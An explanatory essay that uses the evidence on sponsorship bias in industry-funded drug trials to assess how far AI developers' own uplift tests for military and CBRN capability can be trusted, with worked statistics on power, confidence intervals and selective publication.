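# Industry-funded drug trials as a precedent for AI developers that test their own models for military uplift

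## What do drug trials and developer-run uplift tests have in common?

In an industry-funded drug trial, a company pays to test whether its own medicine works. Most of the trials used to decide whether a drug goes on sale are funded this way. The manufacturer usually picks the question, designs the study, pays the people who run it and controls the data. Researchers have spent some fifty years studying how this arrangement affects the results, and regulators, medical journals and legislatures have built safeguards against those effects.

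AI companies have ended up in a similar position. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, test how much their models would help someone design a weapon, choose targets or plan an operation. A high score can commit the company to expensive precautions or a delayed release. Several of these companies also sell to the US Department of Defense, which wants models that are good at military work. Which of medicine's safeguards on company-run trials would work on a developer that tests its own models for military use, and which depend on something the AI industry lacks?

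### The controlled trial

Suppose a company gives a new blood pressure drug to a thousand patients and their pressure falls. The company has learned very little, because blood pressure goes up and down by itself and patients in a study often start taking better care of themselves. The researchers therefore need a control group that takes a dummy pill or an older treatment instead. The difference between the groups estimates the drug's effect.

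A trial has to randomise, which means letting chance decide who goes into which group. If doctors chose, they might steer sicker patients towards the new drug, or away from it, and the comparison would then measure their choices as well as the drug. Blinding is a separate precaution. According to an older FDA article, participants in a single-blind trial do not know which treatment they are getting, and in a double-blind trial the research team does not know either. This keeps hopes, expectations and the wish to please the investigator from distorting the outcome.

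The researchers also name a primary endpoint, the one outcome on which they will judge the trial, before they start. A blood pressure trial might record fifty outcomes, from the reading at six weeks to the number of headaches. By the usual statistical standard, about one comparison in twenty will show a significant difference even if the drug does nothing, so a team that measures fifty outcomes and chooses among them afterwards will nearly always have a significant difference to report.

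All of this goes into a written plan, the protocol. According to *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research from the US Food and Drug Administration, a first trial in people takes 20 to 100 participants. The late trials that test whether a drug works take 300 to 3,000 and last one to four years. A company needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before it applies to sell the drug.

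The sponsor of a drug trial is the party that pays for it and controls it. This is usually the drug's maker, but Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that the sponsor is whichever firm prepares the file and submits it to the regulator, even if another firm discovered the drug. The FDA decides whether the sponsor may begin testing in people and, later, whether it may market the drug. According to Biotility's *drug development overview*, the FDA can make the marketing decision by approving the drug, asking the company to answer questions from the data it already has, or requiring more studies.

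### Uplift tests and the frameworks around them

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. Military uplift is uplift on tasks that add to the capacity to fight, such as weapons engineering, targeting or operational planning. The term applies whether the user is an army with a contract or an armed group with a stolen password.

AI developers use the word "uplift" inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed rulebook, reports that Anthropic ties uplift to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons but gives no methodological definition, and that OpenAI seldom uses the term and, when it does, means the change from one model version to the next. The rulebook prefers "treatment effect" because "uplift" presumes that the model helps. The objection is fair, since some studies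 find that it does not, but "uplift" is now the established term in AI policy.

Uplift tests borrow their design from drug trials. Some participants get the model, others get web search or other ordinary tools the researchers allow, and graders compare their work. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of which were randomised controlled trials with at least two groups. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants, the largest had nearly 5,000, and the median was 110.

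Drug trial methods do not transfer perfectly to uplift tests. Participants know they are using a chatbot, so researchers mostly cannot blind them, and their expectations of AI affect the results. Researchers can still blind the graders. Control groups can also cheat more easily. One interviewee said that people in a clinical trial who do not get the drug probably have no way to obtain it, whereas anyone with an internet connection can find a language model. Unlike a drug, the model can change during the study if the provider updates it or tightens its filters without telling the researchers.

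Capability thresholds give uplift tests consequences like those of drug trials. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict release. Developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, company documents that describe which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if a model is too capable. One framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, sets the threshold at "material uplift" that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". The quoted wording gives no figure for how much uplift is material, although the framework calls uplift something a company can measure in controlled trials. Paskov and colleagues note that European law now requires evaluations of frontier models, and that California and New York require companies to report on theirs. However,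 developers still set their own thresholds.

The developer chooses the test, runs it and interprets the results. OpenAI did this with its model Astra, although the threshold concerned cyberattacks the model could carry out with no person guiding each step, not how much it could improve human performance. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the "Critical" level. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that, after further evaluations, the company believed the model had reached that level. OpenAI had written the threshold, and within a few weeks it both judged the evidence and began to redraft the rules. Its conclusion was inconvenient for the company, because the designation required stronger safeguards. That counts against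 the view that self-testing is worthless, as does the fact that drug companies report trials that fail.

Outsiders lack a way to check a developer's judgments. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board review such judgments. The company has since proposed industry-wide capability limits, which a developer could exceed only after showing adequate safeguards. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the perplexity values that OpenAI published come from its internal code, and third parties cannot verify them.

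### One result, two reports

A hypothetical test shows how much room there is for interpretation. A developer gives 200 military planners the same exercise and randomly assigns half of them to use its model. Thirty of the 100 planners with the model produce a plan that meets the standard, compared with 20 of the 100 without it.

The risk ratio is how often something happens in one group divided by how often it happens in the other. Here it is 30 percent divided by 20 percent, or 1.5. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a ratio of the same form, called the uplift ratio, as the main measure of dangerous capabilities.

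Another 200 planners would have given somewhat different numbers. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. Statisticians calculate the interval for a ratio on its logarithm. The standard error is √(1/30 − 1/100 + 1/20 − 1/100), about 0.25, and the interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of ln 1.5. Converted back to ratios, the interval is about 0.92 to 2.46, so planners may do anywhere from slightly worse to more than twice as well with the model. Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, this is a null result, a finding of no statistically detectable difference between the groups. If the model had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten.

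The company can describe the same data as "50 percent better" in a sales presentation to a defence ministry and as "no significant uplift" in its safety report. Both descriptions are accurate, and both leave out the confidence interval. A drug company wants a large benefit and few side effects, which are separate measurements, whereas a developer testing for military uplift would like the same number to be high in one document and low in the other.

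The risk assessor's sentence is weak evidence because of the test's limited statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the model raises the success rate from 20 to 30 percent, a test with 100 planners a side would detect the increase only about 37 percent of the time, so the more likely result is "no significant uplift". An 80 percent chance of detecting it would take nearly 300 planners a side. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95 percent, which would take almost 500.

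They ask for so much because missing a danger does more harm than raising a false alarm. They also want evaluators to stop treating a null result as proof of safety and to use equivalence testing instead, which means naming the largest tolerable uplift in advance and then showing that the data exclude anything bigger. Their example of a worrying level is a fivefold gain. The planners' data rule out a gain that large, because the interval stops at 2.46, but not a doubling. On this exercise, though, a fivefold gain would have required all hundred planners to pass. If an evaluator picks a task that more than a fifth of people can do unaided, a fivefold gain is impossible.

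*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by contrast, favours a stricter standard of proof for new claims. Under this standard, chance alone should produce the result less than once in 200 tries, instead of the customary once in 20. With 200 planners a side and the same success rates, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 50 tries, which meets the customary standard but not the strict one. The strict standard is right for the salesman's claim, but applied to the risk assessor's, it would make a reassuring result easier to get. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) questions whether a study should aim for a single verdict, and recommends many measurements of success at key points along a procedure. These would teach more about how people use the model, but they would also give an interested party more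 results to choose from.

Published tests have the same problem as the invented one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table of earlier studies, one of which is a 2024 Anthropic trial that put 30 experts into three groups and found "no significant uplift". If the groups were equal, each had ten people. On a pass-or-fail task like the planners', comparing two groups of ten would reliably detect only a rise from two successes to eight or nine. The table also gives uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, with the analysis marked as descriptive.

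Tests with no human participants run into the same limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test in which none of 520 harmful prompts succeeds against a model. That result multiplies the odds that the model fails once in 1,000 tries, rather than once in 2,000, by 0.77, so it is very weak evidence against the higher rate. Kaur argues that medicine learned from its own failures that a trial supports a claim only in proportion to its statistical power.

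### Why a precedent can fail

Drug trials and developer-run uplift tests are similar experiments with similar conflicts of interest, but the same remedies may not work for both. Safeguards in medicine depend on surrounding institutions that may not exist for uplift tests.

Carpenter and Ezell describe the FDA's drug review as compulsory testing combined with a veto, and list the conditions it needs to work. The regulator can specify exactly what it regulates, a molecule. It knows who the firms are and can see that a trial is under way. Toxicologists have long experience of how drugs damage the liver and how to measure it. Doctors and insurers make it hard to sell an unapproved medicine at any scale. Carpenter and Ezell argue that frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Customers can retrain a model after release and change what it can do, developers can test in private, and there is no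 settled science on which harms to count. The two don't rule out applying the FDA's approach to AI, since later policy or changes in the industry could supply some of the missing conditions.

Secrecy makes the military case even harder. Researchers expected never to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, for proprietary or security reasons. The team interviewed only one person who worked at an AI company, despite repeated attempts to recruit more.

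## Do trials paid for by the maker report more favourable results?

Trials paid for by the maker report more favourable results on average. The main evidence is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), in which Andreas Lundh and four colleagues compared studies sponsored by drug and device makers with studies that had other funding. Cochrane is an international network of researchers who review medical evidence.

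The reviewers gathered 75 papers, each of which had compared studies by who paid for them. A typical paper might take all the published trials of one class of drug, sort them by funder and count how many in each group favoured the product. According to *Epistemic Corruption*, an article on drug companies' influence over medical science, the 75 papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

### How often the sponsor's product wins

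Twenty-five of the papers counted efficacy results, which measure whether a product works. Sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results more often, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 in every 100 independently funded studies favoured the product, about 76 in every 100 sponsored studies would, with a confidence interval of 70 to 82.

The 60 is only an example. Whatever the starting figure, if sponsorship caused the whole gap, about a fifth of the favourable results in sponsored studies would not have been favourable under another funder.

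A paper's conclusions are where the researchers say what their results mean. Across twenty-nine papers, sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions more often than independent ones, with a ratio of 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies had favourable conclusions, about 80 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Six papers also checked whether conclusions matched results. They matched less often in sponsored studies, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). If they matched in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones.

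The Cochrane reviewers rated their confidence in the evidence as moderate for efficacy results, meaning that the true value is probably close to the estimate, and low for conclusions, meaning that it may be substantially different. Nineteen papers reported the size of the benefit, but the reviewers could not combine them because the papers presented their data differently and disagreed with each other. The figure of 1.27 therefore describes how often the sponsor's product comes out ahead, but not by how much.

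The ratio changed little after 27 papers were added to the previous edition. That edition, by Lundh, Sismondo and colleagues (2012), covered 48 papers and found a ratio of 1.32 (1.21 to 1.44) for positive outcomes, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, the plan for a later review of surgical trials.

Two members of the 2017 team had also worked on a review published in 2003, which covered 30 studies and found a much larger figure, an odds ratio of 4.05 (2.98 to 5.51) in favour of the company that paid. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so 60 favourable trials in 100 are odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 4.05 gives odds of about 6, or 86 favourable trials in 100. That is higher than the 76 implied by the 2017 figure of 1.27, but the gap is much smaller than the difference between 4.05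 and 1.27 suggests. The two figures also measure somewhat different things, because seven of the 18 comparisons behind the 2003 figure were of economic studies, which assess whether a drug is worth its price.

More recent trials show a similar tendency, although the comparison is weaker than it first appears. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) covers the 600 most cited trials from those years. Of the 409 with any industry funding, 364 reached conclusions favouring the sponsor's product. The share was 92 percent (279 of 303) when industry was the only funder and 80 percent (85 of 106) when there were other funders too.

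Both groups had industry money, so the gap between them does not show how company trials differ from independent ones. A successful trial of a new treatment also probably attracts more citations than a failed one, which would raise both rates. Siena and colleagues say that their results do not necessarily prove bias. They report an odds ratio of 2.9, but the risk ratio from the same counts is 1.15, so the choice of statistic strongly affects how large the gap looks.

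They also found that 90 of 92 non-randomised industry-funded trials favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 274 of 317 randomised ones. Most of the non-randomised trials in the full set of 600 had a single group of patients and no comparison group.

### Harms

Of everything the 2017 review measured, harms are the closest parallel to a test for dangerous capabilities. A company counting heart attacks in a trial hopes to find no more among patients on its drug than in the control group, just as a developer writing a safety report hopes to find no uplift.

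A company looking for a benefit has an incentive to run a study with enough statistical power, because it may lose a product if the study misses a real effect. That incentive reverses when the company is looking for a harm, since a missed effect gives it a cleaner safety record. One might therefore expect sponsorship to distort findings on harms more than findings on efficacy.

The evidence is too thin to tell whether sponsored studies report more favourable results on harms. Cochrane found only four papers that compared harms results by funder. Sponsored studies had favourable harms results 1.37 times as often, a higher ratio than for efficacy, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93. If 30 in every 100 independent studies made the product look safe, the figure for sponsored studies could be anywhere from 19 to 88. The reviewers also rated the evidence as very low quality, which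 means the true ratio is likely to differ substantially from the estimate.

The reviewers nevertheless described the harms results as "similar", and in the journal version of the review Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2018) wrote "no difference". This null result comes from four papers and does not show that sponsorship has no effect on safety results, because the same data are compatible with sponsored studies making products look safe nearly three times as often. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, the 2012 edition found that industry-sponsored studies were less likely to find harms. The 2017 estimate leans the same way but is too imprecise to confirm or overturn that finding.

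A comparison of contraceptive pills in the 2003 review shows what a bias on harms would look like. Eight of nine studies without industry funding found a higher risk of blood clots with newer pills than with older ones, and their combined estimate was 2.4 times the risk. None of the four industry-funded studies found a higher risk, and their combined estimate was 1.1 times. A second analysis, which used many of the same studies, found a smaller gap and a raised risk in both groups. The studies observed women who were already taking the pills rather than assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a regulator who had read only the industry-funded studies would have formed a different view of the newer pills.

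Part of the problem is that researchers report harms badly whoever pays, and sponsored and independent trials can't be compared on a harm that neither group reported. *Selective reporting bias of harm outcomes within studies* examined two sets of systematic reviews. In one set, 76 percent of 931 studies reported the main harm inadequately, and in the other, 47 percent of 8,837 studies did not report it at all. In a sample of 393 studies where the harm was missing, there was reason to suspect selective reporting in 63 percent.

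### Why quality checks do not explain the gap

To judge whether a trial is trustworthy, reviewers normally check how the researchers generated the random order, whether doctors could guess which treatment the next patient would get, how many patients dropped out, and whether the published outcomes match the planned ones. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and independent studies on any of these. Sponsored studies more often had a low risk of bias on blinding, with a ratio of 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50).

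The 2003 review had reached the same conclusion from earlier studies. None of the 13 that examined methods found industry-funded research to be of poorer quality, and four of the nine that ran statistical tests found it to be better. This isn't very surprising, since drug companies have money and experienced staff and have to satisfy a regulator.

These checks mostly concern how well a trial answered its question. They do not cover who chose the question, whether the drug was compared with a weak treatment, or whether the company left other trials of the same drug unpublished. A properly run trial can still be misleading for any of those reasons.

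Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect these biases, and she wanted assessment tools that take the funding source into account. The review team went further and concluded that the gap shows an industry bias that the standard checks cannot explain. That conclusion is somewhat hasty. If the methods are equally good, the results could differ because of a bias that the checks miss or because the drugs themselves are different.

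### Are companies simply testing better drugs?

A company will not usually spend tens of millions of dollars on a late-stage trial unless it thinks the drug will work. A university team may be testing an old medicine for a new purpose, or a drug that no company would fund because it is unlikely to work. If so, company-funded trials would succeed more often even if everyone involved were honest.

The review team in 2003 answered that researchers cannot predict trial results, but this is a weak answer because a company only needs to guess somewhat better than a university does. Comparing research on the same drugs gives a better answer. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* covered meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials. Forty percent of the industry-supported ones recommended the experimental drug without reservation,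 against 22 percent of the others. That difference could have been due to chance, but the researchers had earlier matched meta-analyses closely by drug and disease and found a significant difference.

The most thorough test is the economist Tamar Oostrom's *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), which compares trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders. When Wyeth launched the antidepressant Effexor, for example, it paid for trials that compared it with Prozac, which Eli Lilly made. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding. All 17 trials compared the same two drugs, so differences between the drugs cannot explain why Effexor did better more often when Wyeth was the only funder.

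Oostrom collected 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics and, for each pair of treatments, compared the results of trials with and without the maker's sponsorship. In trials where the maker had sponsored the antidepressant paroxetine, 47 percent of patients on the drug responded, meaning that their depression scores fell by at least half. On placebo, 31 percent did, so the drug's advantage was 16 percentage points. In trials where the maker had no involvement, the figures were 25 and 23 percent, an advantage of 2 points. The difference between the two advantages, 14 points, is the estimated effect of sponsorship for that pair.

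To average across drugs and rating scales, she converted the results to standard deviations, a common unit based on how much results vary. The average treatment beat its comparison by 0.35 standard deviations, and sponsorship added 0.17, or 49 percent of that average. Her standard error gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.07 to 0.27 for the sponsorship effect. Sponsored drugs were also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage, and the average likelihood was 24 percent.

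Oostrom's data confirm part of the rival explanation. Companies do fund trials of more effective drugs than governments and universities do, and they also test them against less effective comparison drugs. Simple comparisons of funders mix these two habits together, although only the first is ordinary business. Oostrom removes the effect of both by comparing only trials with the same drugs on each side, so the 0.17 leaves out whatever sponsors gain from choosing the comparison drug.

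Timing could still matter, because companies tend to run their trials early in a drug's life, and a drug that does well in early trials by chance is more likely to reach the market and then look worse later. When Oostrom adjusted for the time since approval, the effect fell to 0.14, and it was about the same when she used only trials published after approval. When she counted each patient equally instead of each trial arm, it fell to 0.10, which suggests that small trials account for much of the effect. All these estimates remained statistically significant.

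The comparison of rival companies is the hardest result to reconcile with the "better drugs" explanation. When Oostrom used only industry-funded trials, the effect was larger, at 0.25 standard deviations against an average advantage of 0.30. If drug A tends to do better when A's maker pays, and drug B when B's maker pays, the quality of the drugs can't explain both results, but each maker's wish to see its own product win can.

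Sponsorship in the study was not random, so the trials may have differed in ways that the published reports do not record. The effect was smaller for antipsychotics alone, at 0.09, and not statistically significant. Psychiatric drugs may also be a special case, because observers score the patients on a scale, which Oostrom notes leaves more leeway than a laboratory test. She attributes most of the effect to trials going unpublished, which the next section examines.

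### Studies that find no effect

Bührer, Del Giovane and colleagues (2023), in *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, studied 164 trials of heart and circulation drugs from five leading medical journals. They grouped the trials by type of medicine and tested whether industry-funded trials reported larger benefits. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (0.93 to 1.09), where 1 means that both kinds of trial found benefits of the same size and a higher number means that industry-funded trials found larger ones.

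This null result is much more informative than the one on harms because the interval is narrow. Industry trials could still overstate the benefit by up to about 9 percent in odds, but that is far below the 49 percent in psychiatry, though the comparison is rough because the units differ. The study did not hold the individual drug constant either. If companies had been backing better drugs, that should also have pushed the ratio up, and it did not.

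The comparison is weak because it includes few independent trials. Industry was involved in 144 of the 164 trials, which leaves 20 independent ones, although a table in the same paper lists 32. With either number, a few unusual independent trials could shift the result.

In software, *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* (Kakazu, Assis and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 comparisons of online treatments for insomnia. It graded company involvement in each on a five-point scale, from none to every author working for the developer, and found no significant link between involvement and the size of the benefit. The correlation was 0.20, but with 28 data points the true value could lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. Twelve comparisons had some company involvement, and only one came from a paper whose authors all worked for the developer.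 Unlike in the drug studies, the comparisons with company ties were more often of lower methodological quality.

In surgery, five of 11 studies found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not, according to the same plan that reported the 2012 ratio. Most of the studies used samples chosen more or less arbitrarily.

Some studies that found no significant difference by funder still agree with the Cochrane result. One of them, included in the 2003 review, sampled 100 trials from five major journals. New products came out ahead in 30 of its 44 industry-funded trials and 15 of its 28 non-profit ones. That gives a risk ratio of 1.27, the same figure the much larger Cochrane review reported 14 years later. The confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 1.90, so the study was too small to distinguish that effect from none.

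### How much to discount a sponsored result

The psychiatric and cardiovascular findings may both be right. Heart trials count deaths, strokes and heart attacks, which leave little room for judgement, and those in this sample were nearly all large and published in the most prominent journals. Psychiatric trials use rating scales, and many are small enough for a company to run several and publish the best. Funding may therefore influence results most where outcomes involve judgement and unfavourable studies can go unpublished. This explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it directly, and the insomnia study does not support it, since it used a symptom score and found no clear link with funding.

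If this reading is correct, developers' uplift tests are open to the same bias, because graders usually score the work by judgement, the groups are often small, and companies have little obligation to publish. A developer's test of whether its model improves operational plans would be more like an antidepressant trial than a trial that counts heart attacks.

The drug evidence supports a moderate discount on sponsored claims of benefit. Oostrom recommends a substantial one, and estimates that removing the sponsorship effect would have cut the approval rate among the 30 drugs in her sample from 77 to 70 percent, or by about two drugs. That estimate assumes a simple link between trial results and approval, but the FDA also sees evidence outside the published literature. The evidence does not justify dismissing company trials, because most of their favourable results would probably have been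 favourable with any funder.

Readers can't use these figures to correct the result of an individual trial. Dividing a company's reported benefit by 1.27, for example, would be a mistake, because that number describes how often groups of studies favour a product. A given trial may be exactly right, or it may be the only one of four that succeeded.

There is no comparable figure for harms. Four papers are not enough to show whether sponsors understate danger, though sponsors have at least as strong an incentive to do that as to overstate benefit. A developer's finding of "no significant uplift" is a claim about harm, so drug trials give no basis for assuming that such findings are free of sponsorship bias.

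## How does a sponsor's interest get into the results?

A drug company can make a favourable result more likely without falsifying anything. It decides what to compare the drug with, how many patients to enrol, how long to follow them, which trials to send to a journal and who may see the data. Most of these decisions have several defensible answers, and a company that always picks the one most favourable to its drug can measure every result honestly and still end up with a misleadingly good set of results. That would explain why the Cochrane reviewers found industry trials no worse on the standard quality checks but more favourable to the sponsor.

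### Picking the comparison

Sponsors often choose a placebo for the control group. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* (Ornelas, Pazini and colleagues, 2024) examined 82 recent industry-funded trials of monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made proteins used against cancer, immune diseases and some infections. In 43 of the trials the control group took a placebo, and 18 compared one drug with another. A placebo trial can show that a drug works, but a doctor who already prescribes something else wants to know whether the new drug is better.

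When a company does test its drug against a rival's, it also picks the rival's dose. Too low a dose makes the rival look weak, and too high a dose causes more side effects. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) reviews trials that compared the newer antipsychotics with each other. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in the great majority of them, so trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid. Those conclusions cannot all hold for the same outcome in the same kind of patient. The review identifies several possible explanations that don't require anyone to alter data, including the doses, how fast doctors raised them, which patients could enter and how the papers worded their findings.

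The choice of comparison also affects how dangerous a drug looks. If both drugs cause the same harm, the trial finds no difference. A company can also attribute a bad result to the comparison drug. After the VIGOR trial of its painkiller Vioxx, Merck suggested that the older drug in the trial had protected patients' hearts. In the trial of paroxetine described below, the control groups took a placebo or imipramine, an older antidepressant. The doctors raised every imipramine patient's dose to 200 mg a day over the first four weeks, whether or not the patient had improved, and that group had more heart and circulation problems. Without the placebo group, readers could have judged paroxetine's safety only against a high dose of a drug with known problems.

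As in a drug trial, the people running an uplift test choose what the control group gets. The new model's measured uplift is smaller if the control group may use an older chatbot than if it gets only a textbook. Testers can also put little effort into getting the model to show its full ability, which is called weak elicitation and is the counterpart of giving a drug at a low dose. A developer gains from a poorly equipped control group and strong elicitation when preparing a sales presentation, because both raise the measured uplift, and from the opposite choices when preparing a safety report, because they lower it.

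### How much worse still counts as equal

A company may be able to sell a new drug that is only about as good as the old one if it is cheaper or easier to take. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new drug is worse than the old one by more than a specified amount, the non-inferiority margin. The sponsor sets the margin in advance, and the drug passes if the confidence interval for the difference does not extend past it.

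Suppose an established antibiotic cures 80 percent of 500 patients and a new one cures 77 percent of another 500. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from the new drug being about 8 points worse to 2 points better. The company can announce that its drug is non-inferior if the margin is 10 points, but not if it is 5.

Flacco and colleagues (2015) studied head-to-head trials, which compare active treatments with each other. Industry-funded trials designed to show non-inferiority or equivalence almost always gave the sponsor the result it wanted. As Ornelas and colleagues summarise the work, industry-funded trials seemed to be larger than those with non-profit funding, and more of them had registered their protocols, so these were not careless studies. A high pass rate does not prove that the margins for passing were lenient, because a company with a close copy of an existing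 drug would expect to pass. These designs are also not the usual ones. Of the 82 antibody trials, 74 set out to show that a treatment was superior and only seven that it was equivalent.

A non-inferiority trial reverses the sponsor's incentive to be careful. In an ordinary trial, patients who skip their pills and doctors who enrol the wrong patients make the two groups more alike, which hides the benefit the company hopes to find. In a non-inferiority trial, the company hopes to find that the groups are alike, so sloppy work helps it.

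A developer that wants to show its model gives no dangerous uplift is in a similar position to a drug company trying to show that a new antibiotic is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. In Vaccaro and colleagues' equivalence testing, the corresponding margin is the largest tolerable uplift. If the developer picks that margin, it can set it high enough to turn a worrying result into a pass.

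### Too small or too short to find a harm

A trial needs far more people to detect a rare harm than to detect a common benefit. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate of the harm without the drug and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the customary one-in-twenty standard for significance, and the 0.84 comes from a statistical power of 80 percent. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

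Suppose a drug raises the rate of a serious reaction from 1 to 2 in 1,000 patients. The term in square brackets is 0.000999 + 0.001996 = 0.002995, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.001² = 0.000001. Dividing the first by the second gives 2,995, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 23,500 people in each group, or 47,000 in all.

In a late-stage trial of 3,000 people, split evenly, the company would expect one or two reactions in the control group and three in the drug group. By the same formula, it would have at best about a one in ten chance of finding a significant difference. Even if none of the 1,500 patients on the drug had the reaction, the true rate could still be 1 in 500, because at that rate a group of this size would have no reactions about one time in twenty.

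When the outcome is rare, the number of people needed in each group to detect a doubling is roughly 23.5 divided by the starting rate. The full formula gives about 1,140 people per group for a doubling from 2 to 4 percent and about 80 for a doubling from 20 to 40 percent.

A trial's length also limits which harms it can detect. A harm that takes a year to develop will not show up in an eight-week trial. Even when a trial runs longer, the company can publish early results from it. The first report of the CLASS trial of the painkiller Celebrex, for example, covered only six months.

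Companies calculate the size of a trial from the benefit they hope to show, and a trial of that size will usually miss a rare harm, even if no one intends it to. Of all the ways a sponsor's interest can get into the results, trial size most directly favours a null result on harm. A small trial requires no concealment and saves the company money.

The median uplift study that Paskov and colleagues covered would have only 55 people per group in a two-group test. Risk assessors probably worry more about tasks that only 2 percent of people can do unaided than about tasks that 20 percent can do. For a 2 percent task, reliably detecting a doubling of the success rate takes 1,140 people per group, and even a fivefold gain, to 10 percent, takes about 135. A single afternoon's exercise may also miss uplift that builds up as people learn to use the model.

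### Leaving trials out

A company that has run several trials can publish only the ones that went well. Outsiders usually can't tell, because they don't know about the others. Antidepressants are an exception because the FDA keeps its own record of the trials. Companies must register with the agency every trial they intend to use in an application, fix the methods in advance, and later hand over the results and raw data.

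*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA records with journal articles. Erick Turner, a former FDA drug reviewer, and his colleagues obtained the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants, partly through freedom of information requests. The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. For each trial, the team noted whether the FDA had judged it positive on its primary endpoint, then searched for a matching journal article. If they found none, they wrote to the company to ask whether the trial had been published.

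| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with it | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

"Questionable" trials were neither positive nor clearly negative. Some, for example, had missed the primary endpoint but done well on several others.

A doctor who read every published article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94 percent) positive. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials (51 percent) positive. The 11 articles that contradicted the FDA presented a favourable result as though it were the main one. Nine of them left out the disappointing primary result altogether, a practice known as outcome switching, which trial registration is meant to expose.

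Turner and colleagues also measured the drugs' apparent benefit in standard deviations. The average advantage over placebo was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journal articles, about a third more. The journal articles overstated the benefit of all 12 drugs, by 11 to 69 percent.

They also report that, in the FDA's data, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, which was roughly 60 percent of the 0.10 exaggeration. The rest came from the articles' flattering accounts of the remaining trials, which raised the average again, to 0.41.

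The missing trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153. Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers combined all its trials, published or not. The researchers excluded articles that covered several studies at once, so they may have counted a few trials as missing that had appeared only in such articles.

Turner's team could not tell whether companies never submitted articles on the unpublished trials or journals rejected them, since editors also like positive results. All the trials were industry-sponsored, so the study cannot show whether universities leave fewer of theirs unpublished. Oostrom did compare funders, and she attributed most of her sponsorship effect of 0.17 to unpublished trials. The 0.10 that Turner's team found is the right size to support her explanation, though the two studies covered different trials.

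Selective publication of antidepressant trials has since declined. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison of FDA reviews with journal articles for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, covering 30 trials and 13,747 patients. The median trial had grown from 148 patients to 440, but the FDA still judged only half of the trials positive. Companies published all 15 positive trials accurately. They also published seven of the other 15 accurately, or 47 percent, compared with 11 percent of such trials in the older group. Journal articles overstated the average effect size by 0.05, down from 0.10, and the overstatement disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

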